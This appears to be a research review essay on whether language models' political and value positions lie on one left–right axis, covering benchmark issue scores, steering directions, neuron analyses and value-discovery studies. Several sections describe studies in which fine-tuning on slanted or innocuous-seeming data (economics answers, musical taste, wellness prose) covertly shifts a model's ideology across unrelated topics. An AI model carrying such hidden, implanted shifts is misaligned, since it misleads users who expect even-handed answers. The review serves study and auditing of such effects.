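| | Healthcare | Gun control | Immigration | Abortion | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | −0.21 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | −0.21 | 1.05 | 0.50 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
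| Mistral Large | −0.21 | 0.06 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 0.84 |

Of the 39 models with published issue scores, 32 scored exactly −0.21 on healthcare, probably because they gave the liberal answer to every healthcare question. A model that does this can appear more liberal than strong Democrats because the benchmark is their average score, and some of them give a conservative answer or two.

Since the models hardly differ on healthcare, only the other issues can show how their differences are organised. These are the correlations between the published scores for four of them, across the 39 models:

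| Pair of issues | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Immigration and abortion | 0.57 |
| Gun control and police | 0.11 |
| Immigration and gun control | −0.01 |
| Gun control and abortion | −0.07 |
| Immigration and police | −0.19 |
| Abortion and police | −0.27 |

A strong left–right axis would make all six clearly positive. Their average is 0.02, and only the first is distinguishable from zero.

The voters are very different, with a first component that accounts for 32% of the variation in the 46 answers. If all questions correlated equally, that would imply a correlation of about 0.3 between any two questions and about 0.7 between two issue scores based on six questions each.

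Each issue score is noisy because it rests on only a few questions, but even if reliability were 0.5, correcting for it would raise the average only to about 0.05. The range of scores isn't too narrow either, since scores on abortion and policing run from well below 0 to well above 1. A more serious weakness is that many of the models come from the same few developers, so there are fewer than 39 independent cases.

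On this evidence, the left–right axis describes models' shared political position well but does poorly at describing how they differ. From a model's position on abortion, an auditor could make a fair guess at its position on immigration but would learn almost nothing about its position on gun control.

### What the variance measure shows

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models look moderate because strong positions on different issues cancel out. Their main measure of this inconsistency is a variance. On the survey, a conservative answer counts as +1 and a liberal one as −1. For bills and court cases, a model's vote counts as +1 if it matches the usual Republican vote and −1 if it matches the usual Democratic one. If a share p of the answers falls on one side, then:

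- variance = 4p(1 − p)

The result is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who takes each side equally often. The last column below gives the split that each figure implies.

| Group | Variance | Implied split |
|---|---|---|
| Models, bills | 0.66 | 79% to 21% |
| Legislators | 0.19 | 95% to 5% |
| Models, court cases | 0.99 | 55% to 45% |
| Justices | 0.30 | 92% to 8% |
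| Models, survey | 0.60 | 82% to 18% |
| Median voter, survey | 0.79 | 73% to 27% |

On bills, the typical model sides with one party about four times in five. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models as split almost 50/50 between the parties, which is true for court cases but not for bills.

The comparison with politicians is also uneven, because a legislator's vote counts as +1 when it matches their party's usual vote, so bills that both parties support make legislators look loyal. Suppose a member votes with their party on all 60 bipartisan bills and on 34 of 40 divisive ones. The variance of their votes is 0.23 over all 100 bills but 0.51 over the divisive ones. A model's vote on a bipartisan bill doesn't show which party it favours, so a fair comparison would use only the bills that divided the parties.

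A deeper problem is that the formula depends only on p. With only two possible answers, the average determines the variance, and every moderate average produces a high variance. Someone whose mild views fall just left of centre on half the questions and just right of it on the others would score 1, as would someone who combines the most extreme views of both parties. The variance therefore cannot show that moderate averages conceal strong opinions.

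The issue scores are better evidence for that claim and partly support it. Mistral Large is close to strong Republicans on policing but more liberal than strong Democrats on immigration. Across the models, however, liberal and conservative positions don't offset each other evenly. About half of the models' issue positions are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% are more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

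### Noise, role prompts or a further dimension

There are at least three possible reasons why models' votes don't follow party lines. The answers may be noisy, the instruction to play a legislator or judge may change them, or the models may have consistent views that the left–right axis doesn't capture.

Random error cannot explain much of why models' votes on court cases divided almost evenly between the parties while their survey answers did not. For a model that always favoured one party to produce a 55 to 45 split by accident, 45% of its answers would have to flip at random, and repeated runs would then agree barely more than chance. But when Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the median agreement across 31 models was about 0.88 for both court cases and survey questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

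A model's answer can be stable but still arbitrary. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If so, a model might respond to the same irrelevant phrase every time. Rewording the bill would reveal this, but repeating the same prompt would not.

A model told to pretend to be a member of the House, but not told its party, might imitate a Republican on one bill and a Democrat on the next. Aldahoul and colleagues tested alternative prompts only on the survey questions. Among the 33 models that still answered, agreement with the original answers averaged 0.72 without the instruction to pretend and 0.62 when the prompt asked for an answer "as an LLM". Where answers divide evenly, 0.62 means about one in five changed. Some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered no questions without the original wording, so their positions may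 exist only when they play the role.

Models respond to other identity cues. In tests on Brazilian politics, *LLMs are ideological chameleons* found that models moved left when the prompt described the user as left-leaning and right when it described the user as right-leaning.

Models also differ in ordinary conversation, so role prompts cannot explain all of the variation. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models the opening questions from real political conversations with ChatGPT, and three other models judged the replies to 883 of them. The share of liberal replies exceeded the share of conservative ones by 6.3 percentage points for the original ChatGPT replies and by 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast. But 81% of the original replies were neutral, compared with 66% of Grok's. Grok's replies leaned liberal on criminal justice and conservative on war and surveillance.

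This evidence also has weaknesses. The judges agreed only moderately (0.38 on the same kind of scale). About a third of Grok's conservative replies were to requests for alternate histories about Nazis, and a story in which Germany wins the war is weak evidence of conservatism.

NOMINATE placed most models outside the range of both parties on its second dimension, which might indicate a value that legislators lack. Aldahoul and colleagues interpret this dimension as liberalism on civil rights, but their account is inconsistent because they label the upper end conservative and place most models above the Republicans, yet call the models liberal. It is safer to conclude that these models vote in a way that neither party does.

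The reason could be a general habit of voting yes or no. Such habits are stable but neither left nor right. A model that voted yes on everything would side with Republicans on Republican bills and with Democrats on Democratic ones. If each party had sponsored half of the divisive bills, the model's variance would be 1. In Barmettler's Swiss referendums, Grok had the opposite habit and rejected almost every proposal.

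A researcher could separate the three explanations by predicting each model's votes from its left–right position, then examining the votes that differ from the prediction.

| Explanation | After rewording the bills | After changing or removing the role | On new bills about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Departures change | Departures change | No pattern |
| Role prompt | Departures remain | Departures change | A pattern only within one role |
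| Further dimension | Departures remain | Departures remain | The same models depart in the same direction |

One of the roles should specify a party. If a model told it is a Republican votes like one, it can recognise the conservative side of a bill, and its earlier mixed votes were not due to confusion. Half of the bills should also appear in reverse, as proposals to repeal the measure, so that a habit of voting yes is not mistaken for a value.

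### Four political dimensions inside a model

Another way to look for further dimensions is to examine a model's internal activity. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left–right direction mixes separate ideas. They give the example of France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. They replaced the single axis with four:

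| Dimension | Left end | Right end | Topics include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, culture |

The study tests whether models represent these four axes separately. The axes are also those of 8values, an online political quiz, so the study does not discover new dimensions.

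Hu and colleagues assembled about 10,000 left-leaning and right-leaning statements and recorded the internal activity of eight open models as the models processed them. The simplest of their three methods subtracts the average activity for right-leaning statements from the average for left-leaning ones, which gives one direction per dimension. A new statement's position along that direction indicates whether the model represents it as left or right, and adding the direction to the model's activity shifts what the model writes.

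In one layer of a Llama model, pro-market statements (labelled right-wing) lay closer to pro-liberty statements (labelled left-wing) than the labels suggest. A single direction fitted to all the statements would have to place these nearby groups on opposite sides. Hu and colleagues report that learning the dimensions separately removes such confusions.

The economic statements are about taxes and banks, and the society statements are about religion and culture, so their directions could differ because of different vocabulary rather than different values. A stricter test would use the same topic for both dimensions, such as a tax on churches, and check whether the directions still diverge.

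Even a clean separation would show only that a model represents markets and liberty as distinct ideas, and every available model could still favour the same combination of the two. Steering offers a way to connect how a model represents these ideas with how its answers vary. If adding the economic direction changes a model's answers about taxes but not its answers about religion, the two can at least change independently in that model. If both change, something in the model links them, and a developer who adjusts one would have to check the other.

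## Whether training ties unrelated values to a left–right axis

A critic who thinks that deference to experts is left–right ideology under another name can also argue from how models learn:

1. Language models learn from text that people wrote.
2. In that text, many opinions and tastes go together along left–right lines.
3. Training preserves these links, so changing a model's view on one subject changes its views on others.
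4. A dimension that seems unrelated to politics will therefore move with left–right ideology.

If the argument is sound, the two dimensions have a common cause, which is only one of the senses in which one can reduce to the other. Researchers can test the argument by fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a small set of examples, and checking which other opinions change. The results largely support the critic when the examples express a political outlook, but are mixed when the examples express only a taste. Some training also moves models along an axis other than left–right.

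### Links between opinions in people and in models

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) points out that some beliefs go together without any apparent logical connection. In the United States, many of these links follow left–right lines. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) analysed American survey answers from 2017 to 2022 and found that views on trade and regulation varied largely along a single left–right gradient. Malka and colleagues found that in other countries the links are often weak or reversed. The critic can reply that models learn from text, and that politically engaged people, whose views are the most consistent, probably write much of it.

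Models seem to have learned these links and may exaggerate them. When GPT-4o simulated American voters in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024), ideology predicted their votes more strongly than it did among real survey respondents.

A model may also need prompting to bring out what it has learned. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models imitate real people from Chile, France and Brazil choosing between pairs of policies. They gave a Qwen model each person's left–right position as a bare number, then measured whether the proposals that divided its simulated left and right also divided the real left and right. In Chile the correlation was −0.44, but it rose to 0.41 when the prompt labelled the ends of the scale "extreme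 left" and "extreme right". The labels also raised the correlation in France and Brazil. But in the main comparisons, the simulated people varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the real ones. A model can therefore reproduce the left–right divide while losing most of the other differences between people.

### Fine-tuning on openly political answers

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, showed that training a model on politically slanted answers about one topic also shifts its answers on others. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics, including race, immigration and science. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model on 1,000 answers about a single topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. Training on right-leaning answers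 about race made GPT-3.5 strongly right-leaning on science. On the political compass, left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left, and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right.

The study's design made this result more likely. The researchers told GPT-4 to convey the values "typically associated" with each side, so even answers about one topic reflected a general outlook. In the main test, they asked the models for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", so a fine-tuned model may have learned only which ideology to supply. The compass results are less open to this objection because they came from different questions and a different scoring method.

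### Fine-tuning on economics and musical taste

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used examples that look much less political. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. For example, the right-leaning answer on the best tax base favors taxing consumption, while the left-leaning one favors taxing capital income and wealth. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set separately. They also trained versions on 100 answers about musical taste, written in the voice of either a conservative country fan or a progressive fan of pop, indie and hip-hop.

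Another copy of GPT-4.1 judged the political lean of each model's answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The researchers then calculated:

- shift on a topic = average lean after fine-tuning − average lean before
- amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from prompting

Breadth is the range of topics on which the shift is clearly different from zero. The effect of prompting was measured by showing the original model five of the training examples and telling it to keep the same style and values on all topics.

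The table gives shifts on five of the ten main topics. Negative numbers are moves to the right.

| Topic | Right-wing economics | Left-wing economics | Balanced economics | Conservative music fan | Progressive music fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.18 | +0.14 |
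| Relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 | +0.12 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.20 | +0.11 |

The economics training also affected everyday preferences, such as food and holidays, but hardly changed the answers to control questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Accuracy on school mathematics changed by at most one percentage point, so the training had not simply damaged the models. Training on slanted answers to 62 practical finance questions produced about three quarters of the shift, which suggests that ordinary business data could have the same effect.

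Some of the rightward shift has little to do with right-wing content. Training on balanced economics moved GPT-4.1 about a quarter as far to the right as training on right-wing economics did, probably because the model started out left of centre.

Two further tests did not use the judge. In one, the models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded option in each of 159 questions. They picked the left-coded option 23% of the time after training on right-wing economics, 60% after balanced economics and 84% after left-wing economics.

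The other test compared the models' answers to 1,506 Pew survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Training on right-wing economics raised GPT-4.1's similarity to Republicans from 0.66 to 0.70 and left its similarity to Democrats at 0.71. By this measure, the training mostly removed a Democratic lean. The conservative music fan, however, became closer to Republicans (0.68) than to Democrats (0.62).

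The effect was weaker under other conditions. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary assistant examples, the average leftward shift halved to 0.10. The rightward shift nearly disappeared, and only two of the ten topics still showed a clear change. On Gemma-3, an open model from Google, training on right-wing economics moved the judged answers 0.04 to the right, but training on balanced economics moved them 0.06. The right-wing content had a larger effect than the balanced content only in the forced choices, where it lowered the share of left-coded picks by 18 percentage points, compared with 6.5. The researchers did not test reasoning models or reinforcement learning, which matter more in current training.

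Prompting the original model can show whether it already linked these topics. On other topics, five left-wing economics examples produced about 70% of the average shift that fine-tuning did. Five right-wing examples shifted the economics answers almost as much as fine-tuning did (0.21 against 0.26), but had little effect on other topics and moved criminal justice answers slightly to the left. Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting previews the direction of the change and fine-tuning amplifies it. This fits the left-wing results much better than the right-wing ones.

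Five examples may be too few to shift a left-leaning model to the right. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models read long political texts and then answer questions on issues such as gun control. Conservative texts generally changed more answers the longer the models read, while progressive texts usually had their effect early.

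### What a left–right scale can miss

All of these tests measure political lean, including the forced choices, whose options the researchers labelled left or right in advance. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect shifts on dimensions they did not anticipate.

In their food-safety experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about topics such as bacterial growth, in three versions: scientific, pseudoscientific, and broadly accurate but written like a wellness magazine. A judge scored answers on other subjects from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous). The model trained on the wellness version moved towards credulity by 0.49 on health and 0.55 on architecture. It also moved by 0.27 on the hobby questions, where economics training had hardly changed answers on the political scale.

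These results support the premise that training preserves links between subjects, but the links do not follow a left–right axis. The pseudoscientific version of the model scored about 0.6 out of 1 for extremity on prompts that invited far-right views and on those that invited far-left views, while the original model scored about 0.1. The pseudoscientific version tended to endorse any claim framed as a challenge to the mainstream.

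One of Graham and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring deference to experts, though none measures it directly. Users described dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and a judge scored how firmly the model pushed back. The original model scored 0.74.

| Training data | Right-wing version | Left-wing version |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic prose | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Economics, assistant style | 0.78 | 0.75 |
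| Practical finance | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Musical taste | 0.69 | 0.81 |

If respect for medical advice varied with left–right ideology, one column would be consistently higher. The left-wing version pushed back clearly more in two of the four pairs, and the other two show almost no difference. Pushback may also reflect concern for the user's safety more than trust in doctors, so this is only weak evidence against the critic.

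### Tastes without a political voice

The music fans in the earlier experiment had political personalities. For example, when asked what to play for children, the conservative fan recommended Johnny Cash and "lyrics that aren't filthy". Graham and colleagues also wrote 150 answers in the voice of a snobbish expert on classical music, whose politics are less obvious. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 moved right on relationships (−0.19), cultural taste (−0.08) and moral questions (−0.06), but left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10). It did not clearly shift on the other five topics.

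This mixture is probably not just noise, since Gemma-3 also moved left on the environment and right on cultural taste after the same training. Across the ten topics, the two models' shifts correlate at about 0.72, though the shared questions and judge may account for some of that agreement. The simplest explanation is still that both models learned the character of a music professor with traditional tastes and green politics, whose views don't all fall at one point on a left–right scale.

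In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on about 100 repetitions of the question "What's your favorite sports team?", each followed only by a team name. One version learned to name teams from the American South, and the other learned to name teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

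The prediction failed because both models' political answers changed in similar ways, without a clear lean. For example, both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, and both supported abortion. Graham and colleagues correctly cite this experiment as a case of sports preferences shifting political beliefs, but it is evidence against a left–right link.

This result isn't strong evidence against a left–right axis either. The fine-tuned models were partly incoherent, and one model's stated reason for supporting abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Some southern states, such as Florida, are also coastal, so including their teams in both lists would have blurred the contrast. The training may also have taught the models mainly to state opinions, which the original model usually avoided.

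In these experiments, the left–right pattern weakens as the training examples become less political. It is clear for slanted economics and for music fans with a political personality, mixed for the classical music expert, and absent for team names. The critic's argument is therefore strongest for values that people usually express together with a political outlook. Deference to experts may or may not be one of these values, depending on the text a model learns from.

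### General political neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a common cause inside four small open models. They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model on each of Chen and colleagues' six topics. They then measured how differently each neuron, a single unit of the network, responded in the two versions, and listed the neurons with the largest differences for each topic. About 4.35% of all neurons were on all six lists, and they call these "general political neurons". Only about 0.65% were specific to a topic.

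To test what these neurons do, the researchers copied the neurons' activity from a model trained to lean right into the original model as it wrote. This moved the original model's answers to the right across topics. Copying the activity of topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on that topic.

The lists may overlap so much because the score is the raw size of the difference, which could rank generally active neurons high in a comparison of any two fine-tuned models. Comparing a version trained to write formally with one trained to write casually would show how many of these neurons are related to politics. The test prompt also asked for a "leaning perspective", and the judge could answer only left or right, so the neurons may control which side a model takes when asked to take one.

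Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics, while freezing random neurons did not. Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as about 20%, but this seems to mean points on their scale rather than a relative reduction. In one Llama model, the average spread fell by a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. Two thirds of the spread remained, so these neurons are at most part of the common cause.

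### Asking models for unusual combinations

Another way to test the link is to ask a model to combine positions that don't usually go together. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, personas that combined an economic position with a position on government authority. Each model then answered a 70-question political quiz in character.

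Six of the seven models ended nearer to their target when the persona was left-libertarian or right-authoritarian than when it was left-authoritarian or right-libertarian. The average difference was 3 to 11 points on axes from 0 to 100. Grok, the seventh model, showed no such difference. When personas combined economics and social tradition, all seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to their target if the pairing was conventional (left-progressive or right-traditional).

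The models also filled in views that the prompt left out. The personas about economics and government did not mention tradition, but the right-authoritarian one moved every model to the traditional half of the progressive–traditional axis. The other three left every model in the progressive half.

The quiz itself may produce some of the advantage for conventional pairings, because a single question can count towards several axes. The models' starting positions also contribute a little. A model whose score stayed 10 points left and 10 points libertarian of the centre for every persona would still show an advantage of 1.4 points.

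Even so, four of the seven models landed in all four requested quadrants when the personas combined views on economics and government. GPT-5's average distance from its target was 31 points for the conventional pairings and 34 for the others. These models can play a left-wing authoritarian or a right-wing libertarian nearly as well as the usual types, so a prompt can largely override the tendency to link the two kinds of views.

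### Why untuned models look inconsistent

Two opinions that move together under training have a shared cause in that model, but they need not mean the same thing. After training on right-wing economics, GPT-4.1 chose starboard over port 58% of the time, up from 47%. Starboard is the right side of a ship, so the word "right" probably connects the two, even though a preference for starboard is not a free-market value.

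The fine-tuning results also seem to conflict with results from models that researchers have not fine-tuned. In the issue scores that Aldahoul and colleagues published, a model's position on one issue is usually a poor predictor of its position on another. If opinions share a cause, one might expect them to correlate across models too.

Models' positions on different issues can be almost uncorrelated and still shift together under political training if existing models differ little in their general left–right lean. Suppose a model's position on each issue is the sum of its general lean and an independent part for that issue. If the general lean has a standard deviation of 0.1 across existing models and the independent parts 0.4, any two issues correlate at only 0.06 (0.01 ÷ 0.17). Political training that moves a model's general lean by 0.3 moves its position on every issue by 0.3. If researchers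 train half the models to the left and half to the right by this amount, the correlation rises to 0.38 (0.10 ÷ 0.26).

Graham and colleagues deliberately varied the slant of the training data across versions of one model, which made the general lean easy to see. Even if the same links between values existed in all models, a search across commercial models could therefore find only a weak left–right axis, while a search across politically fine-tuned copies of one model would find a strong one.

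## What searches find when they are not limited to politics

The fine-tuning experiments measured political lean because the researchers chose to look for it. Learning how often a left–right axis appears when no one is looking for it requires a search that starts without political questions or a political scale. Researchers have run such searches on preference data, advice from language models, real conversations and decisions about applicants.

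Few of the dimensions these searches found are openly political. Most concern how an assistant should answer, such as how directly, how cautiously and in what format. Some of the others match established dimensions, usually basic values listed by psychologists or familiar kinds of discrimination rather than left–right ideology.

### What judges reward in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues removed questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics problems, from seven preference datasets and searched each dataset separately. Their sparse autoencoders learned a total of 160 features whose names passed the test, and 98 of those predicted the judges' choices in regressions that controlled for response length.

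| Dataset | Named features | Features that predict the choice | Strongest effect on win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | 22 | 7 | Refusing the request, −31 |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | 31 | 29 | Prose instead of lists, −48 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 24 | 15 | Avoiding profanity, +14 (tied with three others) |
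| PRISM (conversations about values) | 23 | 13 | An informative answer of several sentences, +44 |
| Reddit (votes on forum comments) | 25 | 12 | Concise, direct advice, +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 16 | 7 | Fulfilling a harmful request, −34 |
| Tulu 3 (a mixture for training models) | 19 | 15 | Coherent, fluent language, +43 |

None of these effects is about politics. Several of PRISM's features concern political subjects, such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but they record whether a response gave substantive information, not which side it took.

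The named features leave out part of what the judges reward. Movva and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a predictor gives response A a higher chance of winning in a comparison that A won than in one that response B won. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The named features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766.

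The features recovered 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing in LMArena, but only 30% in HH-RLHF. A left–right preference in HH-RLHF could therefore be part of the 70% that the features did not recover.

The features seem to reflect reasons that people recognise. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and the search never used these explanations. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons, the explanation mentioned at least one feature active for that pair, while randomly chosen inactive features matched 33% of the time.

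On a generous reading, a critic could place five of the 160 features on a left–right scale. All five come from Community Alignment.

| Feature of the response | Effect on win rate | Side a critic might assign |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | Right |
| Is optimistic and omits social criticism | +12 | Right |
| Does not emphasise tradition or heritage | +6 | Left |
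| Omits social justice, the environment and AI | +5 | Right |
| Emphasises sustainability | −34 | Left |

Five out of 160 is 3%, but the critic can fairly object that the 160 include features unrelated to values, such as a taste for bulleted lists. Nobody expected that taste to line up with left and right, so its failure to do so is not evidence about whether values are independent of ideology. The comparison should include only features that concern what is good, important or permissible.

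By a rough count, 15 of Community Alignment's 31 features describe values, on matters such as authority, community, education, luxury and spirituality. The others mainly describe layout, tone or a subject such as food. The five possible left–right features therefore make up about a third of the values. That share would be a half if a stricter count found only 10 values, or a quarter if a more lenient one found 20.

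The objection does not apply to every preference that looks like style. Whether a model should help with an illegal or sexual request is a question about what is permissible, so a preference about refusals can express a value. These preferences also differ most sharply between the datasets. LMArena's users penalised refusals, often in favour of toxic answers, while PKU-SafeRLHF's judges penalised compliance with harmful requests. The closest established axis is probably the political compass's social axis, which runs from liberty to authority. But a progressive and a religious conservative might both want a model to refuse to write a violent sexual story, so the left–right axis would not separate them.

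### Whether a dislike of sustainability is political

Movva and colleagues attribute the penalty for the sustainability feature mainly to irrelevance, although the feature looks like the clearest political finding in the table. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response urged them to rent or buy second-hand. A beginner who wanted help building a website got advice about choosing a host that runs on renewable energy.

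Other features in the dataset support this explanation. Annotators preferred responses that did not emphasise community (+20) or technology (+19) and ones that avoided an economic framing (+14). They marked down responses that emphasised luxury (−10), well-being (−10) or education (−6). Both luxury and sustainability can be unwelcome in an answer to a practical question, even though they do not belong to the same political side. The dataset's design also encouraged digressions, because the model had to deliberately vary the values it expressed whether or not the request raised any.

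The features about tradition support the same conclusion. Annotators favoured both responses that promoted traditional choices and responses that left tradition out. A consistent right-wing preference would predict only the first result.

However, irrelevance may be only part of the explanation. The penalty for sustainability was more than three times as large as the one for luxury, and annotators disagreed about sustainability more than about most features. If their preferences follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Movva and colleagues estimate, about 10% of annotators favoured responses that emphasised sustainability.

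Some of that disagreement was political. Of the 31 features Movva and colleagues tested, five had effects that differed between annotators with different politics: sustainability, community, technology, food, and cultural or spiritual reflections. The average penalty could therefore come mainly from irrelevance, while part of the difference between annotators comes from ideology. Researchers could separate the two by using questions to which the environment is relevant, such as how to heat a house. If the penalty then remained only among right-leaning annotators, it would look like a political value.

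Of the features this search found, the one about traditional choices that respect authority is the closest to the audit's "deference to credentialed experts". Its effect differed between countries, but it was not among the five that differed with politics. This is modest evidence against the critic, who would expect political groups to disagree about deference more than about food. The evidence is not stronger because the feature mixes authority with tradition and caution, and because "left" and "right" mean different things in different countries.

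### Five factors from 33 models

To find their five factors, Ye and colleagues started with 1,183 value terms from models' output and removed near-duplicates, leaving 123. They then gave all 693 of their subjects (33 models, each under 21 prompts) 123 requests for advice, one designed around each value.

They also scored the subjects on the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, the usual framework for studying human values. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. For example, stimulation and self-direction lie opposite security, conformity and tradition.

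| Factor | Some of its strongest values | Closest Schwartz value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence | 0.65 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security | −0.78 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security | 0.62 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement | 0.66 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism | 0.47 |

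Risk-taking looks like a rediscovery of the contrast that Schwartz calls openness to change versus conservation. Besides its link with security, it correlates at −0.72 with conformity, −0.57 with tradition, and almost 0.6 with both self-direction and stimulation.

But the researchers may have introduced that contrast through their prompts. Of the 21 prompts, 19 name values from Schwartz's scheme. One has the model answer as an assistant that wants an exciting life with all sorts of new experiences, and another as one that wants to obey all rules and laws. Even if the 33 models were identical, these prompts would make some subjects bold and others cautious, and the analysis would return a boldness factor.

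The factor could still describe real differences between models, but the published correlations mix those differences with the effects of the prompts. If boldness varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.6 and across models with a standard deviation of 0.2, the prompts would account for 90% of the variance (0.36 ÷ 0.40). A researcher could remove the prompts' influence by subtracting from each score the average of all 33 models under the same prompt, then repeating the analysis. Any remaining factor would describe how models differ when given the same prompt.

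Rationality is the best candidate for a factor that the prompts did not create. None of them includes a request for logic or evidence, and the factor's correlations with Schwartz's values are all below 0.5. Measurement noise lowers these correlations somewhat. The factor's reliability is 0.72, and if the universalism score had a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation between the two would be about 0.61. They would still not share more than 60% of their variance, although all ten Schwartz values together would predict more of the factor than universalism does alone.

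Ye and colleagues see rationality as a way models differ from people. It may also reflect training that teaches assistants to sound objective. Either way, it is distinct from the audit's deference dimension, since a model that asks a doctor for evidence could score high on rationality and low on deference.

Ye and colleagues did not compare their factors with left–right ideology, but the values within each factor give some indication of how they relate. Social responsibility includes equality, diversity and environmental sustainability, which sound left-wing, but also citizenship and cultural preservation, which do not. Risk-taking has tradition at one end and entrepreneurship at the other, whereas American conservatism usually favors both. No single factor looks like left–right, though a combination of them might, just as left–right becomes a combination of the new axes when the political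 compass is rotated.

The researchers argue that their system describes models better than Schwartz's. A predictor using their five factors identified the safer of two models 87% of the time, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four broad groups of values and 74% for his ten narrower ones. The 6-point gap between the best two is smaller than the margins of error, which range from 9 to 16 points. The comparison also cannot show that the five factors add anything to Schwartz's values. To test this, the researchers would have to add the factors to a predictor that already used his ten values and see whether it improved.

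In an earlier project, *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked more than 30 models what they valued. They used 15 versions of the question and various sampling settings, and counted the result as 525 respondents. The models replied with 43,884 words, 197 of them distinct. Factor analysis and clustering reduced these to three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. Biedma and colleagues conclude that models have a structured, non-human value system.

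Many of the words on the list, such as "accuracy", "helpful" and "informative", describe an assistant's job. Contreras's comparison of self-descriptions with behaviour suggests that a model trained for that job may well list them regardless of how it behaves. Ye and colleagues add that the list has no equivalent of achievement, self-direction or hedonism, all of which appear when models give advice.

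They also object that the words models tended to list together do not follow Schwartz's circle. This criticism is weaker because it assumes that models arrange values as humans do, which is the question in dispute. A search for non-human values could succeed and still produce results that do not fit the circle.

### Values in real conversations

Steering prompts and direct questions both push a model to express values, but most users just want help with something. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025. A language model filtered out the mainly factual ones, leaving 308,210.

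Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in Claude's replies. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. If a user complains that their job doesn't match their role and Claude suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversation in 98.8% of the cases they checked.

The result was 3,307 distinct values. The researchers converted the labels to embeddings and used k-means to group them into 266 clusters, then 26, then five:

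- practical
- epistemic, which concerns knowledge and truth
- social
- protective
- personal

Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions. The most common single values were helpfulness and professionalism, each in 23% of the conversations, and transparency, in 17%. "Filial piety" and "national security" were among the many rare labels.

The absence of a political category from the top five is only weak evidence against a left–right axis, because the program grouped labels by meaning and not by whether they occurred together. If replies that valued the environment also tended to value economic equality and give little weight to tradition, that pattern would be a left–right axis, but the program could easily put the three labels in three different clusters.

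Finding such an axis would require a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each value. The public release contains only the taxonomy and the overall frequency of each value, so outside researchers cannot build that table from it.

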